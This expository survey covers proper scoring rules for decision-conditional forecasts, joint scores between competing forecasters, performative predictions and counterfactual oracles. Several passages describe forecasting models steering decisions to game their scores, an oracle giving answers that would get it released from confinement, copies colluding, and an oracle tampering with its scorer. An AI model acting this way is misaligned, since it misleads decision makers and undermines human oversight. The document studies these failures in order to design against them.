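The town pays the hydrologist the benefit minus a penalty for the squared error of her forecast. With k = 0.1, the embankment is worth 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2.4 to the town, and dredging is worth 3. Her expected pay equals these values, so she recommends dredging. The penalty makes her favour predictable actions exactly as much as the town does.

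If the function is strictly convex, the payment is strictly proper for the full distribution that follows the recommended action. This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, because expected utility is linear and so not strictly convex. Few decision makers are likely to have strictly convex preferences, since they would have to care about every feature of the distribution and never be indifferent to mixing two different distributions.

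### No profit from failure

The number of shares can't be negative, so nobody whose advice might change the decision should be able to bet against the result. An expert who had made such a bet would gain if the decision maker took the worst action, so they would recommend it or keep quiet about its faults. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this restriction also applies with several experts, provided that, given the others' reports, any one expert could still have evidence for any conclusion. In their example, a company that follows its experts' advice can let them buy its shares but must not let them sell shares they do not own.

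This rules out a useful feature of prediction markets, where a trader who knows a price is too high can profit by pushing it down. Decision markets with random choice keep this feature, but without random choice a pessimistic expert can only buy fewer shares.

Paying experts a share of the result also prevents the company from paying them according to how much their evidence changes its decision. Suppose one consultant confirms that the company's existing plan is worth 4, while another finds that the plan would fail but a different one is worth 4. If their evidence implies the same prospects for the company in every other respect, both must expect the same pay, although only the second changed the decision. An expert with no new evidence can also expect to profit from cheap shares.

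Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying for the value of evidence in advance. Before hearing from the experts, the company would estimate how much it would pay to learn what each one knows, and give more shares or a larger fee to those whose knowledge is worth more. An expert whose information is known to be worthless could receive nothing.

If the decision can't affect the outcome, the decision maker can also reward advice she didn't follow. *Beyond Self-Resolution* scores a recommendation by how well the recommended action would have turned out, given what happened. A mayor could ask several people whether to use the park or the banquet hall, and later pay each according to how well their choice suited the weather. A town choosing between flood defences can't do this, because its choice affects whether it floods.

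### How large a share, and who bears the risk

An expert who already knows everything relevant will recommend the best action if paid any positive share of the result. The size of the share matters if the expert has to spend time or money on research. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a company that doesn't know what its experts could discover or what the research would cost them. They measure regret, which is how much worse the company does than if it could direct the research itself and reimburse only the cost.

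Suppose a single expert can do research that would raise expected profit by v. If the company pays him a share α of the profit, he does the research only if αv covers his cost. If the research costs him almost nothing, the company's regret is nearly αv, because it pays him αv for work it could have had for almost nothing. If the research costs slightly more than αv, he doesn't do it, and the company misses a net gain of nearly (1 − α)v. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when α = 1/2.

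With n experts, each should receive 1/(n + 1) of the profit, leaving the company the same fraction. The company's regret can then be as much as n/(n + 1) of the value of the best research. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other kind of contract guarantees less regret. This guarantee is weak, and the shares are much larger than most companies would pay an adviser. The shares are large because the company is assumed to know nothing about the cost of information. If it knows that information costs little compared with its value, a much smaller share is enough.

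Shares also expose the expert to losses. In the flood example, the hydrologist loses $8,000 if the embankment fails, even though her advice was right. An expert who learns that every available action is likely to lose money may want to withdraw instead of reporting it, and the law may not allow the decision maker to collect what the expert owes. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that plain shares of profit avoid these problems if the decision maker can always choose an option with a utility of zero. If the expert buys the shares, the decision maker may also have to pay a fixed fee to cover the expert's possible losses.

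An expert who dislikes risk may recommend the wrong action even if she can afford the losses. Suppose the hydrologist receives $1,000 for each million of benefit, and the value she places on money is the square root of the amount in thousands of dollars. She values the embankment at half of √8, or 1.41, and dredging at √3, or 1.73, so she recommends dredging. Liu and Saona describe a correction by Fang and colleagues for a known attitude to risk, which is to pay the sum whose value to the forecaster equals the intended score. Here the town would square the benefit in millions and pay her that many thousands of dollars, which is $64,000 for a benefit of 8 million and $9,000 for a benefit of 3 million. She then values each result in proportion to its benefit and recommends the embankment.

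The correction does harm if the town has misjudged her. If she is indifferent to risk, the squared payment would make her prefer a 30% chance of a benefit of 8 to a certain benefit of 3, even though the gamble's expected benefit is only 2.4. The gamble would pay her $19,200 on average, and the certain benefit would pay her $9,000.

### Measuring the result

Share payments require someone to put a number on how good the outcome was. This is easy enough for a company that only cares about profit or a town that only wants to limit flood damage, but it is often much harder in other settings, which is why Hudson prefers symmetric scores. He also objects that paying by utility can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker values or her ability to report it honestly, and that a forecast of the probabilities can be valuable in itself.

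Hudson is mainly concerned with powerful AI forecasters. He argues that if people could specify the right utility function, they could train an AI system to maximise it directly and would not need a separate forecaster. He also thinks it is safer for a person to choose an action after seeing its likely consequences than to have a utility function determine the choice.

Oesterheld replies that nobody has to write down the formula in advance. The decision maker can ask for a full forecast for each action and choose the one she likes best. After the action, she judges how good the result was and pays the forecaster accordingly. She therefore makes the choice herself, as Hudson wants. A forecaster who has no idea what she values also has a reason to be honest about every action, because any misreport might lead her to choose an action whose result she will rate badly.

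He also argues that this requires less judgement from her than Hudson's approach does. Under a fixed share, she has to assign a number to only the outcome that happened. To choose between forecasts on her own, she has to compare large sets of possible outcomes and their probabilities, which people do badly. A forecaster rewarded for winning that comparison might look for actions whose forecasts appear attractive, whether or not the results would be good.

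Oesterheld is right that share payments don't require a complete utility function, but Hudson's point that the result can affect the rating still applies when the result is rated afterwards. Suppose the town council rates each winter by the damage reported to it, and one available measure would divert floodwater onto farms outside the town that never report their losses. A forecaster paid according to the council's rating has a reason to recommend that measure and leave the farms out of the forecast. The council won't discover the omission, so it will rate the winter highly and pay in full.

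A human hydrologist with a small share may have too little at stake to search for such measures. Training a model on the council's ratings would select for finding them, and a more capable model would find more. A share of the result rewards the forecaster for whatever the decision maker measures, so it is only as safe as that measurement. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy gains nothing from a high rating, though it may gain from a predictable winter, as the hydrologist's first contract showed.

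## Scoring competing forecasters against each other

If the town hires two forecasters and pays each for being more accurate than the other, neither profits from a predictable winter, because it improves both scores equally. Hudson calls this kind of payment a joint scoring rule and proves that, if the forecasters have the same information, it lets the town take the best measure every time, without choosing at random or putting a value on the result.

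### Why predictable results stop paying

Suppose the town hires two hydrologists, Clara and Dev. Each reports a chance of staying dry for the embankment and another for dredging. The town takes one measure, waits for the winter to end, and works out an ordinary score for each forecast about that measure. Clara receives her score minus Dev's, and Dev receives his minus hers. With more than two forecasters, each receives

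own score − average score of the others

The ordinary score can be any symmetric, strictly proper one. Under the Brier score, someone who reports r for a measure with a true chance p expects G(p) − (p − r)². Clara and Dev both make forecasts about the measure the town takes, so G(p) is the same for both and cancels. If Clara reports c and Dev reports d, Clara expects

(p − d)² − (p − c)²

Her payment depends only on the two errors, and no longer on how predictable the measure is.

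Suppose Clara and Dev both believe what the first hydrologist did, 0.5 for the embankment and 0.25 for dredging. The first hydrologist gained by reporting 0.2 for the embankment. If Clara and Dev both report 0.2 for it, the town still dredges, but each expects a payment of zero, the same as if both had reported honestly.

### How a rival profits from correcting a lie

The town needs to remove the gain from lying and also give someone a reason to correct a lie. Hudson's decision maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. The table shows the results for the town. In each pair of reports, the embankment comes first and dredging second.

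| Clara's reports | Dev's reports | Measure taken | Clara expects | Dev expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | Embankment | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | Dredging | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | Embankment | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6 | Dredging | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.25 | Dredging | −0.12 | 0.12 |

If both forecasters understate the embankment's chance of success, Dev can profit by reporting 0.5 instead. The town believes him, builds the embankment, and charges Clara for her error. If both overstate dredging's chance of success, Dev can profit by reporting 0.25. The town still believes Clara's 0.6 and dredges, so it scores her inaccurate forecast.

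The general proof concerns equilibria, sets of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own. Either hydrologist can guarantee a payment of zero by copying the other, and the two payments add up to zero, so in equilibrium each expects exactly zero. The proof then rules out two kinds of misreport.

First, nobody can make a measure look better than the embankment really is. If someone did, the town would choose a measure that at least one hydrologist had overstated. The other hydrologist could then report that measure's true chance without changing the town's choice, and would expect a positive payment.

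Second, nobody can give too low a forecast for the embankment. If Clara did, Dev could report 0.5. No forecast would be higher, so the town would build the embankment (Hudson assumes a fixed way of breaking ties), and Dev would again expect a positive payment.

So in every equilibrium, both forecasters report 0.5 for the embankment and the town builds it. Reporting honestly on both measures is always an equilibrium, because neither forecaster can expect a score above zero against an honest rival.

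Hudson gives a medical example in which a lone forecaster's incentive to misreport would be deadly. A type of patient in intensive care has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The outcome is easier to predict without extra care, so a lone forecaster scores best by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital then withholds it and never tests the claim. Under the joint score, a rival who reported the true 20% would get the patient treated and be rewarded for the other forecaster's error.

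### Forecasts for the measures not taken

The town still doesn't score forecasts for the rejected measure, so Clara can misstate dredging's chance without penalty unless her error is large enough for Dev to exploit. If dredging has a 0.4 chance and Clara reports 0.2, Dev can claim 0.51, which makes the town dredge, and expect a score of 0.2² − 0.11², or about 0.03. In this case, under the Brier score, no equilibrium includes a report below 0.3 for dredging.

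When dredging's chance is 0.25, even a report of zero remains possible, because Dev would have to exaggerate too much to exploit it. The log score penalises extreme errors more and would rule out any report below about 0.08. Hudson notes that the best score for this purpose depends on the decision maker's preferences and on which chances are likely.

The town could get strict honesty about every measure by always taking one on which the forecasts differ, if there is one. If Clara and Dev both reported 0.1 for dredging, Dev could switch to 0.25, and the town would dredge and pay him for Clara's error. The earlier proof that no deterministic rule can reward honesty about every action doesn't apply here, because it covers only one forecaster. But if the two honestly differ only about a terrible measure, even by 0.01, the town has to take it, so Hudson warns that the rule depends on every forecaster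 knowing the exact truth.

Random choice works better. A lone forecaster has a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen. With a joint score, the decision maker can randomise over only the actions she would accept if she knew the truth. Suppose the town could also remove an old dam, which would leave only a 5% chance of staying dry. It could take the best measure 90% of the time, split the other 10% among any others with a reported chance of at least 0.2, and take one below that only if nothing better is available. With honest reports, it would build the embankment 90% of the time, dredge 10% of the time and never remove the dam. If both hydrologists reported 0.1 for dredging to exclude it, either could raise their expected score by correcting the figure.

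Hudson's theorem places three conditions on the probabilities of choosing each action. A better forecast for an action must not reduce that action's probability to zero. A worse forecast for one action must not reduce another action's probability to zero. Changing the forecast for an action whose probability stays at zero must not affect the other probabilities. Unlike a decision market, the town doesn't have to divide the scores by the probabilities, because in equilibrium each forecaster expects a score of zero from every measure the town might take.

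### Which scores and decision rules work

Hudson also proves that a symmetric score can give these guarantees whatever the decision maker's preferences only if it is the forecaster's own proper score minus the average of the others' scores, plus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. That amount could be a fixed fee, which human experts would probably need because they would otherwise expect to earn nothing.

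Hudson concludes that honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident in AI systems. The theorem supports this for symmetric scores, but giving a forecaster a share of the result, which is not a symmetric score, can also make a recommendation honest.

The joint score suits a wider range of preferences than a share of the result does, because the decision maker only needs a consistent ranking of probability distributions. The council that would rather toss a coin than favour one district could therefore use joint scoring, even though no payment to a single expert can reliably get it an honest recommendation.

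Believing the more favourable forecast may be hard in practice. If Clara reports 0.5 and Dev reports 0.2, the town has to ignore Dev, even if it suspects that he is right. With two forecasters, the town can average the forecasts instead, provided that its preferences satisfy the independence axiom. This axiom requires that mixing two options with the same third option does not reverse the town's preference between them. It holds if the town maximises expected utility, but the council's preference for coin tosses violates it.

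Averaging can fail with three or more forecasters. Suppose the embankment's chance is 0.8 and dredging's is 0.6, but all three forecasters report 0 for the embankment and 0.6 for dredging. Even if one of them switches to 1 for the embankment and 0 for dredging, the averages are 0.33 and 0.40, so the town still dredges. No forecaster can profit by changing their report alone, so the false reports can persist. Two forecasters acting together could change the decision and profit at the third's expense. In a preprint, Hudson proves that averaging works for any number of forecasters if groups can coordinate in this way. Another solution is to pick one forecaster at random and take the measure that forecaster rates highest, so that a correction always has some chance of changing the decision.

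### Vague and numerous options

A forecaster may still be able to influence the decision if the options are vague. "Build an embankment" doesn't specify the height or route, so a forecast could affect both. The town could ask about every possible design, but there might be a thousand of them.

Hudson shows that about ten comparisons would be enough. The town divides the designs into two halves and asks the forecasters what will happen if it goes on to choose from each half. It keeps the half with the better forecast and repeats until one design remains. The forecasters know that later rounds will find the best design in whichever half the town keeps, so for each half they forecast the result of its best design. The town can shorten this by asking another forecaster which design it will eventually choose, then comparing that design with all the others together.

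Detailed options don't help if the forecast affects the outcome in some other way. Suppose householders barricade their doors when they read that the embankment will probably fail. The chance of staying dry with the embankment then depends on the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that knowing only which things can influence which isn't enough to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists, unless fixing the action blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. The town would have to ask for forecasts that also specify what the householders do.

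### Training with the joint score

Hudson tested the joint score in the artificial task with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. The gradient again passed through the simulated user's choice. With ordinary log loss, this had led models to steer that choice.

One version of the joint score compared a model with a frozen copy of itself. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. It then updated the model on each forecast while holding the other forecast fixed.

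Both versions steadily improved the models' accuracy, for the chosen actions and for all actions. The user's results kept improving after the results of users with ordinary models had levelled off. The ordinary models were still the most accurate about the chosen actions because of their steering. The differences in accuracy across all actions and in the user's results were statistically significant.

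The earlier formula for the training gradient explains why the frozen copy works. Let L₁ and L₂ be the model's expected losses on the embankment and dredging, M₁ and M₂ the copy's losses, and π the probability of building the embankment. The part of the gradient that comes from changing the decision is now

[(L₁ − M₁) − (L₂ − M₂)] × (change in π)

When the competing forecaster is an identical copy, every difference is zero, so the whole term is zero. The experiment therefore confirms a result that follows from the calculus. Developers could get the same effect by blocking the gradient through the decision.

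In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Training against an identical copy worked about as well as blocking the gradient. The dropout version removed the steering faster and ended with more accurate forecasts and better results for the user. Its advantage was statistically significant over blocking the gradient but not over the identical copy. Hudson suggests that small differences between the forecasts help because a model gains if the user chooses the action it forecast more accurately than its competitor. The main results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, compared more than two forecasts or first trained the models on past data.

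Joint scores could be more useful where there is no gradient to block. The region that kept the models with the best Brier scores ended up with models that underestimated embankments. If it tested two models in the same town and compared their scores, the town would build the embankment based on the accurate model's forecast, and the inaccurate model would score worse by 0.09.

### Deciding which outcomes to forecast

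Real forecasts may cover too many outcomes for a person to compare. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) use competition to find a shorter list of outcomes. In their example, a company values four results of a software update at 10, 9, 5 and 0.

| | Exceeds target (10) | Meets target (9) | Minor failure (5) | Major failure (0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
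| Keep old software | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% | 7.60 |
| Install update | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 7.45 |

The company should keep the old software, even if a forecaster combines the first two results into "success". But if the forecaster also combines the two kinds of failure and the company treats them as equally likely, the update looks better, at 7.75 against 7.40 for the old software.

No payment to a single forecaster can reliably produce a summary that is both short and sufficient. It would have to reward the shortest summary most whenever that summary was sufficient, so a forecaster could give the same summary when it wasn't. Hudson and colleagues therefore let a second forecaster split the categories in the first one's list. Both have a reason to keep the list short, but if the split changes the company's decision, the first forecaster makes a large payment to the second. In equilibrium,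 the first forecaster gives the simplest list for which no further detail would change the decision. Another version combines this contest with a joint accuracy score to elicit honest probabilities as well.

In one experiment, a model learned to reveal only the pixels that a second model needed to recognise a handwritten digit. It revealed an average of 34.9 of the 784 pixels, and the second model was right more than 98.5% of the time. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help Claude Sonnet 5 choose between two programs without seeing their code. Describing the contest in the prompt led to fewer tests and better choices than ordinary requests for a short list of relevant tests. The second forecaster never took its turn, so this shows that the description is a good instruction but doesn't show that competition works. Training with the actual rewards shortened the lists for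 six of eight open models, mostly with little change in accuracy. None of these experiments tested whether forecasters are honest about the results of actions.

### When forecasters know different things

A forecaster who knows more than her competitor again has an incentive to steer the decision. Suppose both hydrologists believe that the embankment has a 0.5 chance of working, but Clara has a new survey and gives dredging a 0.4 chance, while Dev gives it 0.1. If both report honestly, the town builds the embankment and Clara's expected score is zero. If she instead reports 0.51 for dredging, the town dredges, and her expected score is 0.3² − 0.11², or about 0.08. Like the trader who corrected solar's price, she wants the town to choose the measure on which she has the largest advantage.

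Dev also has a reason to adjust his report. His forecast for dredging counts only if the town dredges, and that choice would suggest that Clara was optimistic about dredging. He should therefore report what he would believe after learning that, which may differ from what he believes now.

Hudson lists this as an open problem, but considers it less worrying when both forecasts come from one model. The dropout experiment gives some support for that view, since the two forecasts differed and the model still didn't learn to steer. But dropout creates small, random differences that the model can't predict. Two companies' models, trained on different data, might be able to predict where each has the advantage. The 2026 theorems assume shared beliefs, and the experiments use the same model for every forecaster. Paying one expert for a recommendation and another for a forecast still works when they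 know different things, but the town would then have to put a value on the result.

### Collusion and reaching equilibrium

If Clara and Dev secretly share their earnings, their total is zero whatever they report. They can't profit at the town's expense, but they also lose nothing by lying, so a dredging contractor could bribe them both for almost nothing. To get Clara alone to report 0.51 for dredging while Dev reports honestly, the contractor would have to pay her at least 0.07, her expected loss from the lie.

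Hudson and colleagues argue that an AI system without memory can play both roles without an incentive to collude. A lack of memory prevents the two copies from making a deal in advance, but each copy may still expect the other to give the same report as itself. It then expects a score of zero whatever it reports, so it has no reason to report honestly. The proofs don't cover this case because they assume that each forecaster treats the other's report as fixed.

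The proofs also don't show that forecasters will reach an equilibrium. Suppose two models both report 0.2 for the embankment and 0.25 for dredging, and learn by making small changes to their forecasts. A model that raises its embankment forecast to 0.21 gains nothing, because the town's decision stays the same. It would gain only by jumping above 0.25, which it might never try if it makes only small changes. Hudson's simulated user always chose partly at random, so even a small correction could affect its choice. The experiments therefore don't show whether models would learn to be honest with a decision maker who always takes the action that looks best.

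## Counterfactual oracles and forecasts nobody acted on

A published forecast can change the outcome even if the decision maker's action stays the same, as it did when householders barricaded their doors. One remedy is to hide a few forecasts at random and score only those. The forecaster then scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody read the forecast. That prediction is honest, but its readers may have wanted to know something else.

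### Forecasts that stay true after publication

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money, so if the newspaper publishes r, the chance of a run becomes f(r). The forecaster has no single belief to report, because its belief about the run depends on what it publishes. A *fixed point* is a forecast with f(r) = r, which is still accurate after people react to it. They use fixed points as their standard of honesty.

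Sometimes there is no fixed point. The health officials who ordered distancing could make every forecast wrong because their reaction jumped at a reported chance of one half. If f has no jumps, a yes-or-no event always has a fixed point. Since f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, the graph of f must meet the line f(r) = r. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces this result to 1954 papers by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon, who were answering earlier claims that nobody could correctly forecast social events in public.

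### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate

Suppose the chance of a run is 0.16 + 0.2r, where r is the forecast, so each extra percentage point in the forecast makes a run 0.2 percentage points more likely. The only fixed point is r = 0.2. The table shows what a forecaster paid by the Brier score can expect.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
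| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.160 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | −0.154 |
| 0 | 0.16 | −0.160 |

The best report is 0.1, although the forecaster knows the chance will then be 0.18. The low forecast calms some readers, which makes a run less likely and the outcome easier to predict. Up to a point, this gain outweighs the penalty for understating the chance.

The tangent formula gives the size of the error for any smooth proper score. A forecaster who publishes r expects

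G(r) + G′(r)(f(r) − r)

At the best report the slope of this expression is zero, unless that report is 0 or 1, so

r − f(r) = f′(r) × G′(r) / G″(r)

The left side is the error in the published forecast. On the right, f′ measures how strongly the forecast influences the outcome, G′ is the slope of the truthful expected score and G″ is its curvature. For the Brier score, the right side becomes f′(r) × (r − 0.5). In the example, this is 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08, which equals 0.1 − 0.18. The error is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the best report is 0.5.

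Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a smooth enough family, the best report is almost never a fixed point, whichever smooth strictly proper score is used. They also derive upper limits on the error. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the limit is half the steepest slope of f, or 0.1 in the example.

They then simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, in which the actual probabilities were a linear function of the forecast. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the actual probabilities in straight-line distance, equivalent to an error of seven percentage points on a yes-or-no event. These cases don't represent any real audience, but they show that large errors can occur without carefully chosen examples.

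The score can also favour a bad outcome over a good one. In their bank example,

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points. The newspaper could publish 0.1, which would be accurate and have an expected Brier score of −0.09. But the report with the highest expected score is 1. Announcing a certain run makes one 94.6% likely, for an expected score of −0.054.

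A forecaster can reach a fixed point by ignoring its own influence. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast, observes how often runs follow, and publishes that frequency next time. In the example with one fixed point, a first forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.26, then 0.212, and eventually 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several common training methods behave like this under suitable conditions. In the example with three fixed points, the process ends at 0.1 if the first forecast is below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it is above. The process doesn't favour the more predictable result, but a first forecast above 0.6 could still ruin the bank.

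### Scores that allow for the influence

For a yes-or-no event, a designer can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a G for which the ratio of G′ to G″ is small everywhere. With G(r) = e^(kr), the ratio is always 1/k. If f′ is at most 0.2, setting k = 20 keeps the error within 0.01.

The drawback is that the penalty for a small misreport varies greatly with the forecast. It is proportional to G″, which with k = 20 is about 22,000 times larger at a report of 0.75 than at 0.25. A person would have little reason to be careful with low forecasts, and a model trained on such a score might learn to make them badly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this kind of guarantee has the same flaw, and that it worsens exponentially as the allowed error shrinks. If there are several fixed points, the score also favours the highest or the lowest of them. With G(r) = e^(kr),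 it would favour the forecast of 0.9 for the bank run.

With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. The possible forecasts of three outcomes form a triangle, and G can be pictured as the height of a surface above it. If moving the report along a contour line shifts the actual probabilities uphill, that shift raises the expected score. Only the surface's curvature along the contour counteracts this gain, and for a given slope that curvature depends on how sharply the contour bends. To keep every possible error tiny, every contour would have to bend so sharply that it closed into a tiny loop, but tiny loops around a single lowest point can't fill the triangle.

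*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits. The forecaster should report the chance of the event before the forecast had any effect, and the expected fine grows with the report's distance from that chance. In the simple bank example, an expected fine of 2.4 times the squared distance would move the forecaster's best report from 0.1 to 0.18, close to the honest 0.2. But if the forecaster also receives a strictly proper score, no fine makes honesty exactly optimal unless the chance is 0, 0.5 or 1. Replacing the score with a flat salary makes honesty optimal, because the report then affects only the fine. However, the auditor has to recognise a wrong forecast without already knowing the right one, and Chan sees no clear way to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

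### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a worst case in which the oracle is far more capable than its users and at least one possible answer would lead them to release it from confinement. If being released brings the oracle the highest reward, it will give that answer whatever the users ask.

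Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows.

1. Someone asks about a quantity F that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle produces an answer, o, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random draw decides, with some small probability ε, whether to erase the answer.
4. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle with a proper score, S(F, o).
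5. Without an erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle's expected reward is therefore

ε × (average of S(F, o) when an erasure happens) + (1 − ε) × 0

The oracle can't change ε, and an answer that nobody reads can't change F, so the ordinary argument for proper scores applies. With the score −(F − o)², for example, the average after an erasure is minus the variance of F, minus the squared distance between o and the mean of F. The oracle can't affect the variance, so its best answer is the mean of F given an erasure. For a yes-or-no event, this is the probability of the event when nobody reads the forecast. An answer that persuades people to release the oracle earns nothing, because people see it only when the reward is zero.

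The draw must come after the answer, so that the oracle can't prepare one answer for the scorer and another for its readers. As Paul Christiano argues in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, if a learner can't predict which cases will count for training, there can be no noticeable difference between those cases and the rest. The draw must also be independent of F. If a firm erased answers only on quiet trading days, the oracle would learn to predict profits on those days.

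*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of causes and effects. The world in which people read the answer doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) applies the idea to a system without rewards, which simply predicts the next observation in a sequence. The system makes each prediction as if it had just seen a signal that its prediction will be erased.

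### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If investors and customers read it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The table shows the results for the company that earned 6 when nobody read the forecast.

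| Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the forecasts that people read. Under the formula, if a forecast equals the profit a company would earn with nobody reading it, the company earns 30% more than forecast once people read it.

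An oracle penalized for its squared error, measured after publication, would instead forecast 10.5, the fixed point. Both forecasts are honest, but 6 is what the company would earn without the forecast, while 10.5 is what it would earn if that forecast were published. When the counterfactual oracle's forecast of 6 is published, the company earns 7.8.

### When the unread world is the right one

People often consult a forecast in order to prevent what it predicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a warning about a future risk should ideally make itself false. If the health officials never saw the forecast, they wouldn't order distancing, so a counterfactual oracle predicts that an outbreak is certain. When they do read the forecast, they order distancing and prevent the outbreak. The forecast turns out wrong, but it gave them the information they needed. The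 question of what would happen if nobody read the forecast has a definite answer, even though no fixed point exists.

The forecast of 6 is less useful to an investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn, because it is too low by 1.8. Armstrong suggests comparing the oracle's prediction assuming erasure with its prediction without that assumption. The investor could tell from a gap as large as the one between 6 and 10.5 that the forecast itself has a strong effect.

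Heitzig's more basic objection is that anyone who has read an answer is no longer in the world where nobody reads it, and knew this when asking. If people's reactions affect the outcome, the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. Heitzig would rather have an answer that stays true after people read it, but doesn't want the oracle to choose among several fixed points. In the bank example, choosing between 0.1 and 0.9 amounts to choosing whether the bank fails, and a capable system might learn to make such choices for its own ends. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes that a system release only predictions that its predictor would still make after accounting for their effects, and acknowledges that there may be several such predictions or none.

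Heitzig proposes reporting a range of values and fixing in advance the rule that determines the range. The simplest version assumes that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, that small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump, and that publishing a range never leads to an outcome outside those its individual values would produce. The range then runs from the outcome without any forecast to the fixed point reached by repeatedly publishing the latest outcome as the new forecast. For the company, the range is 6 to 10.5. The system must predict how people would react to answers it has never given. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because outcomes are observed only for the published answer.

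### When hidden answers leak

The argument for the counterfactual oracle assumes that after an erasure, nobody acts on a forecast of F. People who wanted the erased answer may break this assumption. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle. Suppose people ask a second oracle about the company that would earn 6, but give up if that answer is erased too. The second oracle still forecasts 6. The first oracle is now usually scored on the profit after people have read the second forecast, so it forecasts about 7.8.

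If people keep asking the same model until they get an answer, every erasure ends with a published forecast. The scored profit is then always 70% of 6, plus 60% of whatever the model currently forecasts, so training pushes the forecast to 10.5 and the erasures achieve nothing. In an essay on AI oracles, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein expect operators to do something like this, perhaps by rephrasing a question or splitting it into parts. Answers to related questions can also reveal the erased answer, even if nobody intends to get around the erasure.

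Two organisations can cause the same problem without breaking any rules. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. When one oracle's answer is hidden, people can still read the other's. With the company's profit, each oracle would learn to forecast 4.2 plus 60% of the other's forecast, and both would settle at 10.5. If the organisations used the same random draw, so that both answers were hidden together, both oracles would forecast 6. But every organisation with an influential forecast would have to use that draw.

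*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that hiding one model's predictions is probably not enough. It suggests asking a model to predict a world with no powerful AI systems, since a world where such systems exist but everyone ignores them would be strange in other ways. Hudson and Treutlein point out that predictions about a world without powerful AI may be of little use for some questions, such as how to regulate AI. They add that nobody can train a model on that world's outcomes, because no random draw can produce it. They suggest imagining a world where the oracle is replaced by a simple predictor that always gives the same set of probabilities. People there would still have a forecast to read, so they would have less reason to look for another.

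### Learning from few scores

Suppose a firm asks its oracle 1,000 questions a month and erases 1% of the answers. Each month the oracle receives ten scores and the firm loses ten answers. Raising the erasure rate speeds up learning but loses more answers. The firm could first train the model on historical records, but these can't show how the model will behave once people read its answers. In records from before the oracle existed, the company always earned 6, so a model that predicts the unread world and one that looks for fixed points would both learn to forecast 6. They differ only after people start reading the forecasts, when the second model switches to 10.5. A few erasures would then reveal its error, because the company still earns 6 when nobody reads the forecast.

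*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a system whose answers are erased only in the world model it uses for planning, so people can read every answer. But because no answer is actually hidden, there are no real outcomes against which to test the system's predictions of what happens when nobody reads its answer.

The random draw also offers little protection against a rare bad answer. Christiano's argument implies that a model can't systematically behave well in hidden episodes and badly in the others. But if the firm erases 1% of answers, there is a 99% chance that someone reads a model's first harmful answer before any score can correct the model.

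### Tampering with the score

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer. Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* examines this assumption and presents the design as a form of ordinary machine learning. In the comments, Alex Turner objects that a physical machine computes the score, so a capable oracle might try to interfere with that machine. Making the scorer hard to hack would then be much like the original problem of confining the oracle.

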